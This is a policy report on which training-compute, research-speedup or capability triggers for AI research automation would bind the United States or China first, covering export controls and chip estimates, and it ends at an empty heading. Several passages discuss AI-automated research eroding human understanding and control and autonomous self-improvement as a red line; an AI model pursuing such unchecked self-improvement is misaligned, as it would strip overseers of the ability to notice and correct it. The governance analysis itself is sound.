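# Compute and Capability Triggers for AI Research Automation: Which Would Bind the United States or China First

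## What is a trigger for AI research automation, and when does it bind a country?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do a growing share of the work of designing, testing and training new AI systems. The United States and China could agree today on obligations that begin only once this automation reaches a certain point. Such an agreement needs a trigger, which is a defined measurement and the level at which the obligations take effect. The obligations might be to admit inspectors to a laboratory, to report every large training run, or to stop training models above a set size. The two governments have not agreed on any such trigger. The choice of measurement would matter because one country could reach a threshold for computing power years before the other, but reach a threshold for something else only months before it, or after it.

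### Why governments might want one

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss where AI research automation was heading. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading companies were already using their best models to build the next ones, often before releasing them to the public. The models helped mostly with engineering, such as writing code, fixing bugs and keeping experiments running. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Humans still largely formed the hypotheses and decided which experiments deserved scarce computing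 time. Models have become far more capable since that meeting.

Two dangers grow as AI research becomes more automated, according to Toner and colleagues. First, people understand and control less of the research, partly because they have more output to check and less time to do it. Second, if progress speeds up, everyone outside the laboratory has less time to notice and respond to new capabilities. Competition pushes even companies that dislike these effects to automate.

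AI research automation is a matter for treaties because it could take governments by surprise. A company could speed up its research enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company. Governments that wait for visible harm may act too late, but heavy restrictions now would be a burden imposed to prevent a danger that may never arrive. A trigger lets governments decide now on restrictions that take effect only if a set threshold is crossed. Several AI companies already have such triggers in their safety frameworks, which call for stricter security once a model reaches a stated ability to automate research. Scientists from China and the West have also focused on this threshold. Toner and colleagues note that the statement Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and others issued from Beijing in 2024 listed autonomous replication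 or improvement first among the red lines that AI should not cross.

### The disagreement over speed

The workshop's participants did not agree on what happens as automation increases, and Toner and colleagues sort their expectations into four models.

In the "explosion" model, AI at first makes research perhaps 20% more productive. Better AI then automates more of the work, and the productivity multiplier rises to 10, 100 and 1,000 as each bottleneck is overcome. The "fizzle" model starts the same way, but each round of research yields too little improvement to sustain the next, so capabilities level off even though machines do most of the work. A third model is named after Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less because the other parts limit the overall speed. If AI writes code but cannot think up research programmes, research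 moves only as fast as people can think them up. In the "expanding pie" model, progress may be very fast, but it continually requires new kinds of human contribution, so people remain central.

Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle this in time, because each camp can explain the other's best evidence in its own terms. When models in 2025 struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic could see a limit on general intelligence, and an optimist could see poor software tools that someone would soon fix. When the share of automated tasks rises, the optimist sees a feedback loop, while the sceptic answers that the easy tasks were automated first and the point where progress stalls is now closer.

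An official who expects AI progress to plateau can readily sign a conditional agreement, believing the condition will never be met. An official who expects an explosion can sign too, because the obligations would apply if one began. But the two are likely to disagree about where to set the trigger. In an explosion, the time between "noticeable" and "out of hand" may be short, so the second official wants a low threshold, which the first regards as a restriction on ordinary software tools.

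### Where the talks stand

Official contact between the United States and China on AI is recent and limited. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection by scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing, traces it to a government meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

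The first exchange under the current arrangement took place in September 2026 during a round of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the leaders agreed to set up a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state agency Xinhua. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Xinhua bulletin uses only "artificial intelligence".

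Describing the American agenda on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent afterwards announced an agreement narrower than either position, that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI. Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. The two leaders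 are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Even the incident channel lacks a threshold. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of which incidents a government must report, who would staff the channel, or what should follow an alert. Settling these questions is much easier than agreeing on a trigger for research automation, because a government gives up little by sending a warning but may give up a great deal under a binding obligation. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe but thought substantial cooperation unlikely soon, because both countries treat AI as a field of economic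 and military competition. The Tsinghua scholars are more hopeful about modest steps, including joint discussion of how to evaluate models and common ways to classify risks, both of which any test-based trigger would need.

### Three things a trigger could measure

**Training compute** is the total computation that goes into producing a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a chip). The trigger level would be a number of FLOP, as in the thresholds that some AI laws already contain. Inspectors can observe chips, electricity use and hours of running time, but they have to infer everything else. A FLOP count indicates research automation only if models trained with that much compute can do AI research, and this relation changes whenever a developer finds a way to get the same ability from less compute. The total also depends on the counting rule, and is larger if the rule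 includes failed runs and preliminary experiments as well as the final run.

**Research speedup.** Research speedup is the rate of AI progress with AI assistance divided by the rate the same researchers would reach without it. A speedup of 1 means AI gives no net help, and a speedup of 2 means a year of work brings two years of unaided progress. Only the assisted rate can be observed, so someone must estimate the unaided one. Toner and colleagues mention one usable measure of progress, the amount of compute a developer needs to bring a model to a fixed level of prediction error. Suppose a company halves that amount every four months and estimates that its staff would have taken eight months without AI. Its speedup is 2. If another expert estimates six months instead, the speedup is 1.5, even though the company's actual progress is the same. Impressions are a poor guide to the unaided rate.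 One study that Toner and colleagues cite found that AI tools slowed some programmers down. Companies also hold the data and have commercial reasons not to share it.

**Autonomous research capability.** This trigger is a demonstration in which examiners give an AI system research tasks, withhold human help and score the results. From the scores, they infer that the system would do as well on a real project and that its developer would use it that way. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks in levels, from software and hardware engineering, to running experiments, to proposing new ideas, to directing a whole research campaign. As of January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Realistic tests need a company's code, data and records of past experiments, which are proprietary. Public substitutes may have leaked into the training data, so a high score could reflect memory.

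Since a capability exists before anyone puts it to use, a demonstration should tend to come before a measured speedup. The length of the gap depends partly on chips. A country might have a system that passes the test but lack the computing power to run thousands of copies of it, and Toner and colleagues expect access to compute to strongly affect how much an organisation can accelerate its research. Two countries that pass the same test at about the same time could therefore reach the same speedup at very different times.

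### What "bind first" means

Even after the two governments have chosen a measurement and a level, the question of which country the trigger binds first can be read in three ways, and the answer can depend on the reading.

The simplest question is which country reaches the trigger level first, which concerns only the measurement. A country's crossing time is the date on which it reaches that level. The binding gap is China's crossing time minus that of the United States, so it is positive when the United States crosses first and negative when China does.

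Which country is legally bound first depends on the activation rule. Under individual activation, the agreement binds only a country that has crossed the trigger. If the United States crosses in January and China in October, only American laboratories are bound for those nine months. Under joint activation, the first crossing binds both countries, so both have duties from January. The binding gap then indicates only which country's laboratories triggered the agreement, because both countries must comply from the same date.

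The remaining reading is about which country loses most from the obligation. The losses can be unequal even when the obligation takes effect for both countries on the same day. A ban on training any model above the trigger level, for example, immediately stops the leader's next model, but it may be months before the follower is able to train anything the ban forbids. An obligation to admit inspectors affects both countries at once, and the one with more to hide may lose more, even if it was the second to cross the trigger level.

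A trigger has no effect if nobody detects that it has been crossed. An agreement could count from the crossing itself, the developer's declaration or an inspector's finding, and these dates may be months apart if the research is secret. Toner and colleagues stress that outsiders' knowledge of research automation comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release, and they suggest that the United States and its allies consider collecting intelligence on foreign companies. The calculation below gives the true crossing time, which is the earliest date on which an agreement could take effect.

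### Calculating the gap

Many quantities in AI grow by a roughly constant factor each year. If m(0) is a country's measure today and g its growth rate, the measure after t years is

m(t) = m(0)·e^(gt)

where e is the constant 2.718…. Setting m(t) equal to the trigger level L and solving for the time gives the crossing time:

T = ln(L/m(0))/g

Here ln is the natural logarithm, used to convert a multiple of today's measure into the time needed to reach it at this rate of growth. If L is below today's measure, T is negative and the country has already crossed L.

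Now let both countries grow at the same rate, and let R be the American measure divided by the Chinese one. Subtracting the American crossing time from the Chinese one removes L from the expression and leaves

binding gap = ln(R)/g

The gap between the two crossings is the number of doublings the follower is behind, multiplied by the time one doubling takes. If the American measure is four times the Chinese one, China is two doublings behind. If the measure doubles every six months, China reaches any given level a year after the United States. If it doubles every three months, the delay is only half a year, so a lead that is large as a ratio can be short in time when growth is fast. The gap does not depend on the level L, so negotiators who raise L delay both crossings equally.

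That last result no longer holds if the growth rates differ. In an illustrative case, the United States still starts with a fourfold lead, but its measure grows fourfold a year while China's grows eightfold.

| Trigger level, as a multiple of today's US measure | US crosses after | China crosses after | Binding gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 months | 16 months | +4 months |
| 16 | 24 months | 24 months | 0 |
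| 64 | 36 months | 32 months | −4 months |

The trigger's level now decides which country crosses it first. If each government wants the other to cross first, the one whose country leads but is growing more slowly gains by pushing for a high level, and its rival gains by pushing for a low one.

The formula suits training compute best, because a total of operations can grow steadily. A system either passes or fails a demonstration, so m has to stand for the underlying ability. One candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The evaluation organisation METR tracks it, and Toner and colleagues describe its trend as fairly uniform. Research speedup fits the formula less well because it starts at 1 when AI gives no help. A modeller has to decide whether the whole ratio grows exponentially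 or only the part above 1, and the two choices can give different gaps from the same data.

Using a constant g also assumes one answer to the disagreement at the CSET workshop. That assumption is reasonable if human bottlenecks keep progress steady. In a fizzle, a capability measure may level off below L and never reach it. In an explosion, g rises as automation advances, and it rises first for the leading country. That country crosses L sooner than the formula predicts while the other still grows at the old rate, so the gap is wider than ln(R)/g, unless the leader's methods and models spread to the follower fast enough to raise its growth rate too.

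## Which country would a training-compute trigger bind first?

The United States would cross a training-compute trigger first. Based on public figures at the end of 2026, China would reach the same level roughly two years later, though plausible assumptions give a lag of anywhere from about a year and a half to more than four years. Much of this range exists because the leading American developers rarely publish how much compute they use to train their models. The rest comes from different assumptions about growth rates and disagreement over which compute to count.

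### How to count the operations

The first way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed, and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain in practice. An Nvidia H100, the usual reference chip for AI, can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Sixteen of them at 50% utilisation do 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The same chip runs at half the speed on 16-bit numbers, so an inspector who knows the chips and the dates but not the number format can be wrong by a factor of two.

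The other way starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the corrections. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and only these active parameters count. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

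A developer usually knows a model's total training compute before training begins. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model designed to fit a fixed compute budget, which its developers calculated from the 512 Nvidia B200 chips they had for about 70 days. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, that budget would be a little under 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The main attraction of compute as a trigger is that inspectors can measure it before a model is finished. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can test a model until it exists, and a dangerous one may then be impossible to contain. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests miss dangers nobody thought to test for.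 A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP passes a 10^26 threshold when it is one-fifth complete, so inspectors can catch it partway through, perhaps months before the public hears of the model.

The drawback is that compute is only loosely connected to ability. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, more compute reduces a model's prediction error smoothly, but practical skills can appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The article therefore recommends using a compute threshold to select models for closer examination. The uncertainty is worse for AI research automation because, as MIRI concedes, nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train an automated AI researcher.

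### The thresholds in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it on returning to office. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The Commission can change the threshold without full parliamentary approval, which Al Ramiah and colleagues consider essential when algorithms improve so quickly. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

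China's closest equivalent is the AI safety framework from TC260, its national cybersecurity standards committee, which is guidance and not a statute. The framework has a separate tier for advanced systems near 10^26 FLOP, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. South Korea uses roughly the same figure as a reference point. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which targets a comparable threshold. The GCSP article also describes a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, for an international reference band of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, combined with evidence of unusual capability.

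Negotiators would probably start from 10^26, because officials in both countries already use it. But the number treats the two countries very differently.

### The largest runs, and the gap between them

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, estimates that the largest known run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Larger runs have very likely followed. The largest AI data centre is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A smaller one, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. If each delivered 10^15 useful operations a second, the site could perform more than 5 × 10^27 operations in three months, ten times the Grok 4 total, although in practice it also has to serve customers. Estimates for American models are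 often uncertain. Epoch AI labels its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 speculative.

Chinese developers publish more than American ones, so outsiders can estimate their models' training compute. The model card for DeepSeek's V4-Pro lists 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens, while The Decoder gives the token count as 33 trillion. Those figures imply between 9.4 and 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the European threshold of 10^25. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, released in July 2026, has 104 billion active parameters. Its training would have taken about 10^25 FLOP with as much data as K2, or about 2 × 10^25 with as much as V4-Pro. To reach 10^26, it would have needed 160 trillion tokens, about five times as many as V4-Pro. The highest firm figure for a Chinese model is 2.5 × 10^25, for ByteDance's Doubao-pro, in Epoch AI's list of 33 models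 above 10^25.

Dividing Grok 4's total by Doubao-pro's gives a ratio R of 20. Epoch AI finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Moonshot's largest run grew between threefold and sevenfold in the year between K2 and K3, so the same growth rate for both countries is a reasonable starting assumption. In the formula, fivefold growth means g = ln(5), and the binding gap is ln(20)/ln(5) = 1.86 years, or 22 months.

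| US run as a multiple of China's | Gap at 5× growth a year | Gap at 4× | Gap at 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (illustration) | 12 months | 14 months | 21 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 20 months | 30 months |
| 20 | 22 months | 26 months | 39 months |
| 50 | 29 months | 34 months | 51 months |

The 14-month figure is an illustration that assumes a ratio of 5 and fourfold annual growth, and it doesn't describe an actual pair of runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese developers as having about a tenth of their leading competitors' compute, which gives the ratio of 10. That ratio holds for the largest runs if all developers put the same share of their compute into them. The ratio would be 50 if an American company had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP without announcing it and the largest Chinese run had used 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

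Fivefold annual growth in training compute may not last. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the increase since 2018, and Epoch AI suggests that runs could stop getting longer after 2027. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A slowdown would lengthen the period in which a compute trigger binds only American laboratories.

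The gap at 10^26 FLOP is a partial check on the table's estimates. According to Epoch AI, the first model above that level was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. More than 21 months later, no Chinese run with public figures has reached it. Unless a Chinese developer has done so in secret, the gap is already longer than every estimate for fourfold or fivefold growth in the table's first two rows.

The lag in capability is much shorter. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index of general capability, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts Kimi K3 about five months behind. If American laboratories crossed the compute threshold in January under individual activation, Chinese laboratories could by August have models as capable as the ones that triggered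 the restrictions, and remain unrestricted for more than another year. More efficient algorithms and the spread of American methods account for much of the difference between the two lags.

### How the level changes the answer

With equal growth rates, the formula gives the same gap at every level, but it assumes that neither country has crossed the level yet. If the United States has already passed it when the agreement takes effect, American obligations begin that day, and the gap is only the time China still needs to reach it. The table below assumes individual activation, an agreement that takes effect now, and largest training runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the United States and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in China, both growing fivefold a year.

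| Trigger level | Where the number appears | US bound after | China bound after | Delay between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's proposed ban | at once | at once | none |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | at once | at once | none |
| 10^26 | SB 53, revoked US order, near TC260's tier | at once | 10 months | 10 months |
| 10^27 | top of the Strategic Foresight Group's band | 5 months | 27 months | 22 months |

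The 10^26 trigger that looks like common ground would therefore bind only American companies for most of a year, or for about a year and a half if the compute used in Chinese runs grew by only 2.5× a year. Raising the trigger to 10^27 would give the United States five months before it was bound and China more than two years. The United States would lose those five months if American companies have already done larger runs in private.

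The number of companies affected also depends on the level of the threshold. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold that at first covers a few American laboratories would, within a few years, cover much of the industry in both countries.

Under joint activation, a training cap of 10^26 FLOP would limit an American company's next run to a fifth of the compute used for Grok 4, while a Chinese company could still use four times the compute of the largest known Chinese run.

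### A line that both countries have already passed

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a training-compute trigger far below the compute used in today's largest runs. They want to prevent anyone from building AI much more intelligent than people in every field until developers know how to do it safely, which might take decades. They would also halt development before AI can automate AI research, because such AI could lead to superintelligence within months or a few years.

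A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. To enforce this, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (chips of any type with the combined performance of 16 H100s) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms, which could otherwise keep improving AI even with training runs capped.

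Existing models already exceeded the limit when Scher and colleagues wrote. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. MIRI says a run at the limit would cost only about a million dollars, and its separate explanation of the thresholds gives several reasons for setting them so low.

MIRI's main reason for setting the limit low is that developers cannot reliably predict a larger model's dangerous abilities from its error rate, and they can predict the error rate itself only if algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. It also thinks existing models may be close to some dangerous abilities, and mentions signs that AI was speeding up work at AI companies. Another reason is the delay before any treaty takes effect,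 which MIRI imagines as one or two years. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model trained at the limit after that delay would match one that takes 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

A higher threshold would be easier to enforce, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more conspicuous than one of 10^24 on 1,000. MIRI favors the 10^24 threshold despite this difficulty. It doubts that inspectors could reliably find every cluster of 16 H100s, but notes that a cluster that size would have to run for 730 days to reach the threshold. One reader of MIRI's explanation warned that officials might dismiss a threshold at a tenth of the European one and a hundredth of the Californian one. Another argued that if 10^20 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, no cap could be enforced, so planners should concentrate on limits that inspectors can police. Both objections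 are reasonable, but the first is about politics and doesn't show that the higher thresholds are safe.

Under such a ban, it doesn't matter which country crosses first. The largest known American run is 500 times over the limit and the largest Chinese one is 25 times over, so both countries would have to stop at once. The important difference is in what each would keep. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, so the United States would retain its more capable ones, as well as far more chips to run them on. China would keep models several months behind, and both would have any models already released for download. Scher and colleagues still count the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. This is consistent with the United States keeping its present advantage in models, because it could no longer extend that advantage through larger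 runs.

The drafters would also have to decide how to count further training of existing models. If the count started at zero on the day of signing, each country could add up to 10^24 FLOP to its best existing model, which would favour the United States. If the count included compute already used to train the model, neither country could train its best model any further.

### What belongs in the count

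There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Broader counting rules include other work as well. If a rule doubles both countries' totals, both cross the threshold earlier and the gap between their crossing dates stays the same. If it multiplies the American total by a and the Chinese total by b, the gap changes by ln(a/b)/g.

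**Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.** In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and its developer's software rewards success. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples. The EU and California count both towards their thresholds. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is 3–6% short of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold on pre-training alone, so a modest amount of later training would put it over. A rule that counts this later training favours whichever country does proportionally less of it. If it doubled the American total and added a quarter to the Chinese one, the gap between the countries would grow by three to four months, assuming compute grew fivefold a year, but no public figures establish that the countries differ in this way. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would instead have treated a covered model as a new one if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more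 than the largest known Chinese run used in total.

Counting failed experiments towards the trigger would probably favour China. A leading laboratory has to run its own, whereas a follower can often see from the leader's products which direction works, as scaling01 argues in explaining China's recent progress. Counting experiments can also change which of a company's models used more compute. GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, but its total was probably higher once experiments are included. Auditors would struggle to apply such a rule, because an experiment may contribute to several models or to none. When Epoch AI compared final runs with all research computing at OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, it had to match each company's reported spending to models released a quarter later, and the Chinese accounts covered different periods.

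**Synthetic data** is training material that an AI model produces, and the EU counts the compute spent on making it. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six, so a developer that generated all its data with a model of the same size would add a third to its total. The rule makes little difference to a company that takes its data from someone else's model. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. If each exchange ran to 5,000 tokens and Claude had 100 billion active parameters (both assumptions), producing all that text took about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, while Kimi K3's pre-training took at least 600 times as much.

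**The teacher's training.** Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A rule that added the teacher's training compute to the student's total would strongly favour the United States. A Chinese model distilled from an American one of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would immediately count as over 10^26, so the gap between the two countries' crossing dates would shrink to the time between the two models. The American date would not change, since the teacher would already have crossed the threshold. But the rule would cover more American products, because American companies also distil their own models. For example, scaling01 thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from its Mythos Preview.

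The rule would have to count shared training only once, or it could greatly overstate the compute used for a distilled model. arxiviq's *Kimi K3* describes how Moonshot trained separate versions of the model for three kinds of work at three levels of effort, then distilled them into one. If the rule counted all nine teachers' training toward the student, the same pre-training would count ten times, once for each teacher and once for the student, and a model of 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP would appear to have passed 10^26.

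Proving that a foreign teacher was involved is harder. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, told Axios that Kimi K3 is too good for distillation to explain its performance. DeepSeek's report on V4 describes distillation between the company's own models but, as The Decoder observes, does not confirm the common suspicion that DeepSeek also learns from GPT or Claude. AI-written text is now all over the web, so almost any new model has learned a little from older ones. Negotiators would need to set a minimum amount of borrowed output below which the teacher's compute does not count. The higher they set it, the more Chinese models would avoid having that compute counted, while American models distilled in-house would remain far above the minimum.

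## How do chip export controls change who a compute trigger binds?

American export controls slow the growth of Chinese training runs, which probably lengthens the period in which a compute trigger would bind only American laboratories. They do not change which country would cross the trigger first. Even under the controls, China very probably has enough AI chips today for a run of 10^26 FLOP, if someone gathered a small part of them in one place.

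### What the United States restricts

In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export powerful AI chips to China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States.

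The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export office of the Commerce Department, has considered applications to sell it to China case by case instead of presuming refusal as before. The seller must show that the exports will not reduce the supply for American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent party in the United States has tested the product, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also lists a 50% cap on volume. The new policy did not cover Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

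Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China despite having American approval, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported in November. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

Chinese companies could also rent chips that they could not buy. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia, then sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this trade. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters anywhere in the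 world now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". Data centres already above that level have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers.

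Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the rule's threshold is about 750 H100s. At 50% utilisation on 8-bit numbers, 750 H100s would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations in three months and take more than four years to reach 10^26. BIS adds together data centres that share their work over a network, so a company cannot avoid the rule by splitting a training run among several sites. The United States has therefore already set a compute threshold for Chinese companies training on American chips abroad, and it is well below any that the two countries are likely to negotiate.

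Other controls limit what China can make for itself. In August 2025 BIS ended an exemption that had let some foreign chipmakers send American tools to their factories in China without a licence. BIS said it would grant them licences to keep those factories running but not to expand or upgrade them. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Enforcement can take years. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for shipping about $126 million of equipment to China through South Korea in 2021 and 2022.

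Congress may soon write much of this policy into law. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve the move, and that the final text could appear within days.

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it addresses remote access.
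- The Chip Security Act would oblige companies to keep track of advanced AI chips after export, either by location or through inventory checks, so that officials can spot diverted ones.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, with 150 days for allied governments to align their own controls. Negotiators softened the part on servicing, so companies would need American permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban.

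A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let Commerce officials block Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The November rule already does much of this, but a later administration can withdraw a rule more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

### How many chips each country has

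Outsiders have to estimate each country's stock of AI chips from sales figures, satellite images and leaks. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In a 2025 sample of large AI computing clusters, it found about 75% of the computing power in the United States and 15% in China. If those shares held for the whole stock, the United States had roughly 11 million H100-equivalents and China roughly 2 million. Both totals are now out of date, and the sample covered at most a fifth of the world's capacity. The ratio between the totals, about 5, is more useful than either number, and it is much smaller than the ratio of 20 between the two countries' largest known training runs.

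Smuggling may account for a large part of the Chinese stock. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about 1.1 million H100s. The figure would be higher if many of the chips were Blackwells, which do more work per watt, and lower if many were older models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on December 3 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

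Estimates of Chinese production also vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's best chip then had about three-quarters of an H100's total processing performance, so 200,000 of them would equal about 150,000 H100s. Kessler was defending the controls, so he had reason to present them as effective. Some industry forecasts were several times higher.

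The best clue to how much computing capacity Chinese companies rent is the business that the November rule has disrupted. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. At an assumed $2 an hour for each H100, that would rent about 180,000 of them for four years. Some of those customers may not be Chinese, and Chinese companies may have other contracts that the count doesn't include.

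### Is China already under a compute limit?

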